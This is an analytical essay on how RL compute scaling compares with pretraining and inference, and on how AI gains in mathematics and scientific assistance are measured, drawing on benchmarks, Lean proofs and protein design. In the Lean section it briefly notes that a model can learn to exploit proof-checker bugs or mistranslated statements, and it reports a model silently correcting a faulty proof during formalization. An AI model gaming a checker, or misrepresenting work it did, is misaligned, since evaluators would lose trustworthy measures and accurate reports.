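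Models pretrained on more games also tended to improve faster. Suppose one model scores 40% at the reference amount of reinforcement learning compute and gains 5 points from each tenfold increase, while a model with more pretraining scores 50% and gains 8. The second model would still score 42% with a tenth of that compute.

But pretraining has diminishing returns too. For the 20-million-parameter model, the best share of compute for reinforcement learning rose from 5% with a small total budget to 32% with a large one. This makes sense, because a barely trained model solves few puzzles and so earns few rewards, whereas a well-trained model gains less from pretraining on more games. For larger models, Shen and colleagues used their fitted formulas to estimate a best share of about 20% at 50 million parameters and 28% at 680 million.

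Those percentages are for small chess models and count arithmetic operations. Generating rollouts one token at a time usually leaves chips partly idle, so 28% of the operations would probably take more than 28% of the chip time. The best share for reinforcement learning also depends on the goal. Reinforcement learning steadily raised pass@1, but it left pass@16 nearly flat or slightly lower for all except the smallest model. A developer who can sample 16 answers and check them all might do better with more pretraining.

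To see why, the researchers compared each model's three most probable moves before and after reinforcement learning. On easy puzzles, training mostly made the model more confident in a correct move that it already favored. On hard puzzles, training more often raised a correct move from a probability below 5% into the top three than it did on easy ones. But it also more often strengthened a wrong move that the model already favored while the correct move stayed outside the top three, which makes extra attempts less useful. The models learned to consider more candidate moves but not to look further ahead, and they still struggled with lines of more than five moves.

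Shen and colleagues also checked the pattern on mathematics. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter language model on up to 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text, then applied the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to 14 versions saved along the way. Versions with lower loss again reached higher final scores, and those with more pretraining improved faster. The results are encouraging, but all 14 versions came from a single pretraining run, and the researchers didn't look for the best division of compute.

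Pretraining loss is a good predictor only when the models being compared have had similar reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), whose *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* includes Anthropic's loss curve, points out that pretraining loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning stage. The Chinese technology site IT之家 lists figures from Kaplan's analysis in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

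| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had the best pretraining of the four but scored below both reasoning models. Part of their lead comes from thinking for longer, which developers also have to pay for.

### More training or more thinking

In October 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord estimated that a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute improves performance about as much as a threefold increase in inference compute. He based his estimate on the two graphs that OpenAI published with o1. Neither graph has numbers on its compute axis, but Ord judged that each covers about a hundredfold increase. Over that range, o1's AIME score rose from about 20% to 80% with more inference compute and from about 33% to 66% with more reinforcement learning.

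The training line is half as steep as the thinking line, so the same improvement takes twice as many tenfold increases in compute. Training with 10 times the compute helps about as much as thinking with 3 times the compute, and a 10,000-fold increase in training compute helps as much as a 100-fold increase in thinking compute. A later OpenAI graph fits this fairly well. Across o1 and o3 together, a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised the AIME score from about 26% to 88%.

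Scaling up reinforcement learning was still cheap while it made up a tiny part of the cost of training. If it costs 1% as much as pretraining, increasing it tenfold raises the total cost of training from 1.01 to 1.10 times the cost of pretraining, or only 9%. If it already costs as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total from 2 to 11 times the cost of pretraining, making training 5.5 times as expensive. Ord thought that xAI's Grok 4 had reached this point by July 2025 and that other developers were close behind. Further gains from reinforcement learning would then no longer be cheap, and progress would depend more on letting models think for longer, which costs money every time someone uses them.

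Ord also calculated that reinforcement learning compute would have to grow a millionfold to match the improvement from one GPT generation to the next. He equated a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute with a thousandfold increase in inference compute, then applied the ratio from the o1 graphs. This estimate is much less reliable than the tenfold-for-threefold one, because it multiplies two rough conversions and extrapolates far beyond the data.

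The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo objected that Ord compared the two methods only where both still worked well. More thinking eventually stops helping, and training raises the level at which that happens. Kokotajlo asked whether xAI could really take Grok 4 as it was before reinforcement learning, give it 100 times the inference compute, and match the finished model.

Ord replied that this was largely the point. He had already argued that most of the benefit of reinforcement learning came from letting models use longer chains of thought, so a developer has to pay for both the training and the longer thinking. Kokotajlo expected customers to accept the cost, since a model that can do longer tasks is worth more. Ord doubted that consumers would, because many pay around $1 a day and few would pay more than $10, but he thought some businesses might pay far more for uses such as coding.

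Ord had attributed the poor returns to how little a model learns from each reward, compared with predicting every token of a text. Jacob Hilton, an AI researcher, challenged this explanation. He pointed out that if reinforcement learning were always 10,000 times less efficient, the line on a logarithmic graph would shift to the right without changing slope. The slope would be shallower only if efficiency kept falling during training.

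Ord accepted this and suggested that lengthening answers might be part of the cause. If answers lengthen in proportion to the number of updates, as they roughly did for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, then 100 times the compute allows only 10 times as many updates, which would halve the slope. Hilton agreed, but noted that developers could limit the length of answers, and that they had so far increased compute faster than their supply of good problems. By Ord's figures, matching the gain from a tenfold increase in pretraining compute takes a thousandfold increase in reinforcement learning compute. Hilton guessed that it would take a 30-fold to 100-fold increase.

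Hilton's lower range seems a more plausible guide to the future. Ord's slopes come mainly from one company's models on one exam, and the ScaleRL experiments show that better training recipes can change both the slope of the curve and its ceiling. But regardless of the exact slope, each further tenfold increase is expensive once reinforcement learning is a large part of the budget, as Ord argues.

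### The slowdown that Epoch AI expected

Epoch AI had made a similar argument about growth earlier in 2025, in *How far can reasoning models scale?* OpenAI had released o3 four months after o1 and trained it with ten times as much reinforcement learning. At that pace, reinforcement learning would use as much compute as the largest training runs within about a year. After that, it could grow only as fast as training compute in general, about fourfold a year. Epoch AI thought progress in reasoning might then slow too, although better data and algorithms could sustain it.

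Few public figures were available for the forecast's starting point. Epoch AI estimated that reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1 took about 6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, or 20% of the compute used for pretraining, assuming that it involved about 2 trillion tokens. That estimate now looks too high. R1-Zero's 5.3 million rollouts would total only 0.35 trillion tokens even if every one had reached the run's final length limit, and Khatri and colleagues report that the run used 3.75% as much compute as pretraining. But if reinforcement learning compute grows tenfold every four months, a starting point five times lower delays the slowdown by only about three months.

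Developers quickly shifted their spending toward post-training. OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, according to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*. OpenAI also used less total training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won’t* attributes this to better returns from post-training, which OpenAI couldn't yet expand to GPT-4.5's scale.

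Lambert cites an estimate that post-training's share of Anthropic and OpenAI's compute grows from 5% to 55%. This outside estimate also comes from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, and it includes all post-training, not only reinforcement learning.

If this estimate is roughly right, the fastest growth is over. Post-training's share of compute rose elevenfold in under three years, but it can't double from 55%. Further growth has to come from larger compute budgets, and *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* gives a growth rate of about threefold a year for OpenAI. If the two companies' total compute also grew three- to fourfold a year, their post-training compute has grown by a factor of roughly 200 to 500 since early 2024, or seven- to tenfold a year. Post-training compute can now grow only slightly faster than total compute, much as Epoch AI expected.

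Progress hasn't slowed as it might have, partly because pretraining started improving again. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for the newest models, and links the latest drop to major advances in mathematics and cybersecurity. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss has fallen quickly since GPT-5.3 but barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that earlier period came from post-training. Ord suspects that the curve's shape is partly a measurement artifact, but thezvi doubts it.

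A company's overall spending is a poor guide to how it trained any one model. According to IT之家, Kaplan said that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. At the price Epoch AI gives for DeepSeek-V3, about $6 million for 3 × 10²⁴ operations, 10²⁶ would cost around $200 million. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to You. Most of a laboratory's compute must therefore go to experiments, other training runs and serving customers. Even if post-training takes 55% of the total, the share for a particular model could be much higher or lower.

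## Measuring the gain in mathematics

Researchers measure mathematical ability with contests that have numerical answers, private problem sets, written proofs that experts mark, and unsolved problems. These tests have become too easy for AI models in roughly that order. Memorized answers help less on the harder tests, but those tests take more effort to mark and their results are harder to compare between models.

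| Date | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | AIME 2024, one attempt | o1 74%, GPT-4o 9% |
| December 2024 | FrontierMath | o3 25% |
| July 2025 | International Mathematical Olympiad | 35 of 42 points, gold-medal level |
| December 2025 | FrontierMath, Tiers 1–3 | GPT-5.2 40.3% |
| February 2026 | First Proof, ten research problems | About five solved |
| May 2026 | Erdős's unit distance conjecture | Disproved |
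| July 2026 | International Mathematical Olympiad | Full marks |
| October 2026 | About 4,000 open problems | Results on 372 |
| November 2026 | Riemann hypothesis | Proved |

### Contests with numerical answers

AIME is the easiest of these tests to score, but within about a year of o1's release it stopped being useful for comparing the best models. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash scored 94.1% on the 15-question 2025 exam, less than one question short of a perfect score.

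The questions and answers appear online soon after each exam, so a model trained later may have seen them. A model that has memorized 5 of the 15 answers and can solve half of the other 10 questions will score 67%, instead of the 50% it would score without memorization. The safest comparison uses an exam held after both models finished training.

Extra attempts also raise the score. o1 gained 19 points on AIME 2024 when it had 1,000 attempts instead of one. Luck matters too, because a model that can solve 75% of AIME-style questions will typically score about 11 points above or below that on a single 15-question exam. Averaging many attempts at the same 15 questions doesn't remove the luck of which questions came up.

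### Private problem sets

Epoch AI built FrontierMath to be much harder than AIME and kept most of its problems private. Programs still check the answers. When OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, the model scored 25%, according to a post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard excerpted on ooh.directory. A year later, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 Thinking had solved 40.3% of Tiers 1–3, a record at the time. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) lists a May 2026 score of 48% on Tier 4, the hardest tier.

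These numbers don't form a single trend, because the tiers differ in difficulty and the test conditions changed. OpenAI gave GPT-5.2 a Python tool and set its reasoning effort to the maximum. With Python, a model can count in seconds how many of the first ten million whole numbers have some property, which is impractical by hand. Some of the 15-point gain over o3 may therefore come from tools and longer reasoning.

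FrontierMath's problems are private, but OpenAI funded the benchmark and had access to most of them. Even a developer that never trains on such problems can use them to choose between versions of a model, which favors the version that happens to do well on them. FrontierMath also grades only the final answer, so a model can work out a few small cases, guess the pattern and get full credit without a proof.

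### Proofs marked by experts

The International Mathematical Olympiad requires proofs. Contestants have two days to solve six problems worth seven points each, and their solutions can run to several pages, as Scientific American explains. In July 2025, an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six for 35 points. Three former medallists marked its work independently and agreed on the result, according to 24 Канал's *Експериментальна модель OpenAI здобула золото на Міжнародній математичній олімпіаді*. Publicly available models scored far lower. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 13 points on the same problems, too few for a bronze medal, as Inc. Russia (2025) reported.

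The cutoff for gold in 2025 was exactly 35 points, so if the markers had taken off one point for a missing step, the result would have been a silver medal. OpenAI had arranged the marking itself. The Olympiad's president, Gregor Dolinar, said the organization could not validate the companies' methods, including how much compute they used and whether people had helped.

todayheadline's *Mathematicians Question AI Performance at International Math Olympiad* raises another problem: models often write several solutions and submit the one they judge best. Suppose a model can prove each problem in 30% of attempts. Ignoring partial credit, it would average 12.6 points with one attempt per problem. With four attempts and a perfect way of choosing between them, it would average 31.9. Choosing well is a real skill, since the model has no answer key, but a human contestant hands in only one person's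 work.

The Olympiad soon became too easy as well. In an interview published by Epoch AI, the mathematician Daniel Litt said that basically every frontier model had reached gold level on the latest contest. In July 2026, AFP reported that the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu had announced full marks on that year's problems. Seven of the 666 human contestants also earned full marks.

First Proof, a set of ten unpublished problems from mathematicians' own research, is closer to real mathematical work than earlier tests. When its organizers tried GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think, the models confidently produced proofs of all ten, but only two were correct, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*. OpenAI then tried a newer internal model, and the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thought at least six of the proofs were likely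 to be correct. OpenAI later lowered that to five after experts found one wrong, as Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports. OpenAI's researchers had sometimes prompted the model to refine its arguments, so its result isn't directly comparable with the organizers' test.

### Open problems

A model can't have memorized the solution to a problem that nobody has solved, although the answer occasionally turns out to be in an overlooked paper. Solutions to such problems are usually hard to check, so Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems* includes only problems whose solutions a program can check. One problem is to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square table of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. Finding one is extremely hard, but a computer can check a candidate almost instantly. AI had solved 3 of the 50 problems by August 2026,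 mostly less interesting ones, according to Understanding AI. The benchmark leaves out most of mathematics, because a typical theorem needs a proof rather than an object that a program can test.

Developers have mostly chosen their own problems instead. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and OpenAI had outside mathematicians check the proof. In August, the company published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* and estimated that the tokens needed to find the solutions cost roughly $2,000.

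Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI hadn't disclosed how many other problems it had tried without success. Understanding AI guessed that the model had solved at most 1% to 5% of the problems it tried. If it solved 5%, and a failure cost as much as a success, finding the solutions cost 20 times the published amount.

### The October 2026 release as a measurement

OpenAI did disclose the number of problems tried for its much larger release on 6 October 2026. The release contained 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of results. A family can contain a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The model had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, and each solution took on average about as much compute as three hours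 of ChatGPT Pro, according to *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026). OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes equations a month earlier had taken far more compute, using a large swarm of agents and reportedly costing millions of dollars, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*.

Counting each family as one success gives a rate of 372/4,000, or 9.3%. Dividing the number of manuscripts by 4,000 would give 18%, but would count alternative proofs of the same theorem as extra problems solved.

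A success rate of 9.3% on open problems is impressive, but it depends heavily on which problems OpenAI put on the list. If 1,000 of them were far beyond the model, it solved 12.4% of the rest. If OpenAI had added another 4,000 problems the model couldn't solve, the rate would have fallen to 4.7% with no change in the model. A different AI agent's success rate also varied widely between lists. According to an announcement quoted on Backlist, it solved 9 of 353 open problems posed by Erdős (2.5%) and 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences (9%).

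The numerator is uncertain too, because OpenAI counted significant progress as well as full solutions. One of the most celebrated results shows that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros to the right of a line at 7/8. The Riemann hypothesis puts that line at 1/2, so the result is progress rather than a full proof. It was also an exception to the fixed single-prompt procedure. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that some mathematicians suspect the model posed some of the questions itself, which would inflate the rate if it tended to pose questions it could answer.

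Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, has asked OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. Researchers outside OpenAI need the full list to give the same problems to an older model and compare its result with the 9.3%. Even that comparison wouldn't isolate the effect of reasoning post-training, because OpenAI says the groundbreaking results began when it switched to a better base model.

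If each failed attempt also took three hours, OpenAI used about 12,000 hours of ChatGPT Pro compute in total, or 32 hours for each family of results.

Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because one contained a sign error and the other two relied on that manuscript. OpenAI also revised 14 more. The three withdrawn are 0.4% of the manuscripts, but more may be wrong, because a day is far too short to check hundreds of long papers. Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts in his own field, number theory, and found seven relevant.

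According to Buzzard's Xena Project blog in November, about 45% of the papers came with proofs that the proof checker Lean can verify. Other counts differ, partly because they use different units. Infobae gives 42% of the main results, and 机器之心's *翻完OpenAI的722篇数学手稿，我们挑出了最重的30道名题* (2026) gives about 60% of the families. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) gives 127 solved problems. Accepting only those 127 would reduce the success rate to 3.2%, but that standard is probably much too strict, as Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable.

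### How many famous problems have fallen

Taking problems from an independent list avoids relying on a developer's choices. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months. That is more than in all of 1992 to 2025, when no single year had more than four resolutions.

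In an older estimate based on conjectures listed on Wikipedia, AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* found that notable conjectures had a half-life of about 100 years, meaning that half remain unsolved a century after they are posed. At that rate, mathematicians would resolve 1 − 2^(−0.5/100), or 0.35%, of the problems in six months. The actual figure of 32% is about 90 times higher.

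Ranking by mentions favors old problems and those that other work depends on. The Riemann hypothesis, for example, gains a mention from each of the many papers that assume it. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) instead ranks problems by having language models compare their importance in pairs. According to thezvi, the October release alone included 90 of these 500 problems. Both rankings point to a sudden change, but neither measures what a model can do alone, since people with heavy AI assistance produced some of the recent solutions.

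djbinder also tested the idea that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples. It is a reasonable suspicion, because a single counterexample can disprove a general conjecture, and a computer can search through many candidates without developing any new theory. But among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. The October release fits this pattern. 机器之心 searched its abstracts for words such as "disproof" and "counterexample" and found them in about 50 of the 372 families, or 13%.

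The most famous result so far came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a researcher at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with internal Claude models. Alpöge gave Claude more of the credit, according to *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman* (Singal, 2026). The proof shows how far a strong mathematician and a frontier model can get together, but a single success doesn't show how often either would solve similar problems.

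### What a Lean proof settles

Alpöge's proof was 17 million lines of Lean code, and nobody had read all of it when the organizations behind Lean and its main library declared full confidence in it a day later. Lean's core program had checked every step, so people only needed to examine the final statement and the definitions it uses. According to thezvi, Anthropic later used Claude to cut the proof to 76,000 lines, which makes it easier to study but no more certain.

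Developers can use Lean to judge finished results as well as to reward models during training. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) discusses what human readers must still check, including whether axioms were added and whether the Lean statement is faithful to the original problem. Lean can list the axioms behind a theorem, so an added assumption is easy to spot.

The checker can also have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that let every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1 accept a bogus proof a few lines long. Lean's developers have fixed it, and readers can recheck older proofs with the new version. When Anthropic published a genuine 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Buzzard compiled the code himself and ran the standard checking tool on it, according to The Next Web's *The man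 paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*.

People have to judge whether the formal statement is the intended one. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, and called this part of a Millennium Prize problem. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a post by the mathematical physicist Peter Woit, calls that description extremely misleading. Woit says OpenAI proved only "weak existence", roughly that a series of approximations to the theory has some limit. The official description of the problem excludes such proofs unless they also establish properties of the limit, such as a minimum mass for its particles. That wording supports Woit's objection. The Lean code can't settle the dispute, because it is about what the theorem means.

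A Lean proof can also differ from the paper it accompanies. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, asked GPT-6 Astra to translate into Lean a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original equals 1. The model silently used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), so Lean accepted a valid proof of the theorem even though the written proof was wrong.

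They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. One estimate in the paper requires four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean theorem requires five and so proves a weaker result. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). It is therefore fair to count the problem as solved, but mathematicians who want to build on the paper's argument have to check it separately.

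These gaps matter more when developers also train with Lean, because a model can learn to exploit a bug in the checker or a badly translated statement. It will then score well on a test that uses the same checker and statements. Developers can guard against this by rechecking the proofs with a second proof checker and having mathematicians read the formal statements.

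## Measuring the gain in scientific assistance

"Scientific assistance" covers four abilities that need different tests: answering expert questions, reproducing or analyzing existing work, proposing a hypothesis or design, and improving a result in a laboratory. An answer key is enough to test the first, but someone has to run the experiment to test the last.

### Expert questions

GPQA Diamond, on which o1 scored 77.3% in 2024, no longer separates the best models. The top three models on Vals AI's September 2026 list all scored about 95%, and first and third were about one and a half questions apart. Chance alone would typically move a score at this level by three questions, or 1.5 points.

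Humanity's Last Exam leaves models more room to improve. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026) describes how the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI built it. Specialists sent in questions, and the organizers rejected any that existing models answered correctly. About 13,000 of more than 70,000 attempted submissions passed this screening, and reviewers cut these to 2,500. At launch in January 2025, o1 led with 8.3%. By February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 48.4%, while human experts score around 90% in their own fields.

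Later record scores come from models that could use tools. AI Stats' *Humanity's Last Exam* lists 64.7% for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) gives 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2. One exam question asks for Jason's maternal great-grandfather in Greek mythology, which is easier to answer with a search engine, so some of the rise since February may come from the tools.

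The way the organizers chose questions also exaggerates the early gains. Suppose two equally good models can each answer 3,000 of 10,000 questions, with 2,000 in common. If the organizers delete every question the first model gets right, it scores zero on the remaining 7,000. The second still answers 1,000 of them, or 14%, even though it is no better.

The exam also tests subjects other than science. Mathematics makes up 41% of the questions (전, 2026, *AI도 쩔쩔맨 ‘인류 마지막 시험’ 공개… 한국인도 출제*), so a model that improved from 30% to 90% in mathematics and in no other subject would gain almost 25 points overall.

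### Reproducing and analyzing existing work

OpenAI's PaperBench, released in April 2025, tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of a machine learning paper by writing the code from scratch. A grading model marks each attempt against a rubric developed with the paper's authors. The rubrics for the 20 papers contain 8,316 items in total. At launch the best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 21%. Agents get partial credit for sensible code even if it never produces the published result, so the score is not the share of papers reproduced.

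Machine learning papers suit this kind of test because the whole experiment runs on a computer, and some biology papers suit it for the same reason. SecureBio, an organization that works on biological risk, found in its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol excelled at reproducing published biological AI tools.

Scores on data analysis have moved less. On BixBench, a bioinformatics test, OpenAI reported 72.8% for GPT-5, 73.2% for GPT-5.4 and 75.1% for GPT-Rosalind, its model for the life sciences. GPT-Rosalind also came first on LifeSciBench, but Buntz (2026) notes in *OpenAI research and product leads detail GPT-Rosalind capabilities and benchmarks* that the ranking left out Anthropic's models.

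In *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026), Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5 a short prompt and raw laboratory measurements of a chemical sample. In about 20 minutes, the model put the sample's purity at 96.4%, against the contract laboratory's 96.33%. The test covered only one routine sample, and the time saved depends on what the 20 minutes are compared with. The laboratory's finished report arrived after four days, but most of that was waiting, and its records show about two minutes of hands-on work for one of the two measurements.

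### The GPT-6 protein study

On 24 November 2026, OpenAI published *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*. The main laboratory test involved minibinders, small proteins that attach to a chosen target. Many drugs work by attaching to a protein and blocking it, so a minibinder can be the starting point for a drug.

Designing one takes three steps. The designer first chooses a three-dimensional shape that fits the target, then finds a sequence of amino acids (the building blocks of proteins) that should fold into that shape, and finally picks which candidates to make. GPT-6.2 did only the first step, by writing code that generated the shapes. A specialized model called SolubleMPNN proposed the sequences, and other specialized models helped choose the candidates.

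OpenAI's research partner Onava tested 322 candidate proteins, and 35 (10.9%) bound to their targets. Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026) reports that 18 of the 35 (more than half) bound to IL-17A, 8 to VEGF-A, 5 to PD-L1, 3 to IL-7Rα and 1 to TrkA.

In further experiments, GPT-6.2 wrote sequences itself, for shapes that OpenAI supplied or for parts of existing antibodies:

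| Task | Tested | Bound | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| New shapes for five targets | 322 | 35 | 10.9% |
| New sequences for known minibinders | 189 | 109 | 57.7% |
| New sequences for three unpublished shapes | 107 | 14 | 13.1% |
| New binding loops for six small antibodies | 182 | 128 | 70% |
| Redesigned fragments of five therapeutic antibodies | 272 | 179 | 66% |

The high rates all come from tasks that began with a published or existing binder, so interpreting a figure like "70% of designs bound" requires knowing how much of a working molecule the model started with.

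OpenAI's models are still poor at predicting the complete structure of a protein from its sequence. HeadTopics' *GPT-6シリーズが生物学に特化したAIなしでタンパク質を設計できることが判明、実験室での検証にも成功* (2026) gives average scores, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, of 0.16 for GPT-5.6, 0.26 for GPT-6.2 and 0.38 for an unreleased model. The specialized ESMFold2 scored 0.93. Designing a protein may be easier than predicting its structure because a designer can choose a simple shape, such as a bundle of coils, while the proteins used for prediction have whatever shapes evolution produced.

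Memorization could also explain some of the results, since OpenAI hasn't disclosed what biological data it trained on. The best evidence against memorization comes from the unpublished shapes. For one of them, GPT-6.2 wrote two sequences that differed at 44 positions, and both showed signs of binding.

### Is 11% good?

The obvious baseline is RFdiffusion, a specialized model for generating protein shapes. *De novo design of protein structure and function with RFdiffusion* reports testing 95 designs for each of five targets, of which 19% bound. OpenAI's study included three of the same targets, PD-L1, IL-7Rα and TrkA, but only 9 of its 35 binders were for those three. If Onava tested about the same number of candidates for each target, fewer than 5% of the candidates for those three bound.

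But the two studies may have counted binders differently. The RFdiffusion researchers counted a design as a binder if its response at a high concentration was at least half that of a known binder. A looser cutoff would have raised their success rate. They also filtered their designs with AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures, and credited the filter and RFdiffusion each with a roughly tenfold improvement over earlier work.

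A stricter filter can double the share of selected designs that bind, even when the original designs are the same. If 50 of 1,000 designs would bind, a filter that passes 80% of the binders and 20% of the rest leaves 40 binders among 230 designs, or 17%. A stricter one that passes 40% of the binders and 4% of the rest leaves 20 binders among 58 designs, or 34%.

As a broader baseline, Anthropic calls 10–15% typical, based on a public database of designed proteins. GPT-6.2's 10.9% is near the bottom of that range. The result is notable because a general-purpose model did a step that normally needs a specialized one, not because it did the step better. OpenAI's head of life sciences research, Joy Jiao, called the work a proof of principle and said that key stages still need specialized systems, according to UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets*. Martin Pačesa, a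 structural biologist at the University of Zurich, expects specialized models to keep an edge on most individual tasks.

OpenAI could have isolated GPT-6.2's contribution by keeping the sequence and selection steps fixed and changing only the source of the shapes. One group of shapes would come from GPT-6.2, one from RFdiffusion and one from a simple script that places coils against the target. If the script's shapes also reached 10%, the result would be due mostly to the specialized models.

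An antibody that binds its target may still bind far too weakly to be a medicine. Researchers measure binding strength by the concentration at which half the target is bound, so a lower value means stronger binding. Naughton explains in *How to Design Antibodies* that papers often count anything below one micromolar as a success, while drugs typically need nanomolar or picomolar values, a thousand or a million times lower.

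### Claude as the operator of specialized tools

In August 2026, Anthropic tested whether AI models could run whole protein design campaigns. In Shanehsazzadeh (2026), *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude*, two Claude models chose where on each target the proteins should bind and which programs to use, then delivered 30 ranked designs per target. The models used RFdiffusion and other open-source programs to generate the designs. Two outside laboratories made and tested every design without knowing which model had produced it or how it ranked.

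Of 1,320 designs, 354 (27%) bound, including at least one for 14 of the 15 targets. Anthropic excluded a sixteenth target because it clumped during testing. Counting all 120 designs for that target as failures would lower the rate to 25%. For the protein RBX1, 28 of Claude's 90 designs bound, compared with 9 of 245 entries in an earlier open competition.

These rates can't show that Claude is better at protein design than GPT-6.2, because Claude had specialized models for every step. But more than half of Claude's designs for VEGF-A and IL-7Rα bound their targets, which shows that OpenAI's targets weren't unusually hard. OpenAI found 11 binders in total for those two proteins.

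People contributed more to these campaigns than the word "autonomous" suggests. The prompt was about 16,000 words long and contained an expert's working knowledge of this kind of work, and Anthropic had refined parts of it over earlier test runs. The reading list included reports on the RBX1 competition. Each single-target campaign had a computing budget of $10,000. Claude based its ranking of its designs largely on the specialized programs' confidence score, and the ranking predicted binding about as well as that score, but no better. A script that ran the same programs with sensible default settings would have been a useful control.

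The clearest failure was maltose-binding protein, a bacterial protein whose smooth surface is hard to bind to. None of Claude's 90 designs bound it. This was hard to predict from the computer scores, because the median score for these designs was only slightly below that for the VEGF-A designs, 60% of which bound.

That failure is also a reason for caution about OpenAI's computer tests. On one benchmark, 43.7% of designs by an unreleased OpenAI model met the success criteria, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion, but those criteria relied on another program's predictions. OpenAI wrote in *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* that computer tests of protein models are often of limited value.

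### Hypotheses and laboratory improvements

A hypothesis is harder to score than a binder, because a good one may repeat something in the literature. Google's AI co-scientist, announced in February 2025, uses several agents to propose, criticize and rank hypotheses. Researchers at Imperial College London asked it how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. Within two days, its top suggestion was that the DNA can use the tails of many different viruses, which the researchers had found in experiments they hadn't yet published. However, the system had received a related paper about such tails that the team published in 2023. The result is impressive as a synthesis of the evidence, but less convincing as a sign that the system can make discoveries without such a clue.

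OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory to lower the cost of making protein outside living cells. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* reports that the model suggested more than 20 additional ingredients, several of which were in the best-performing mixtures. Only 2 of its 480 plates of experiments had fundamental design flaws. One of the two produced no protein because a unit conversion error left it with only two sugars. The project used one protein and one production system, so the recipe may not work as well for others.

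### Why the gains are hard to establish

Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025) attributes biology's slower gains to the field's dependence on real laboratory work. Even a fast laboratory takes weeks. Twist Bioscience's *Twist independently evaluated Claude's AI-designed protein binders* reports testing 1,260 designs in just under three weeks. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training took 10,400 updates. If each had required three weeks of laboratory work, the run would have lasted 600 years. Developers therefore have to train on faster substitutes, such as exam questions and computer scores, and hope that the skill carries over.

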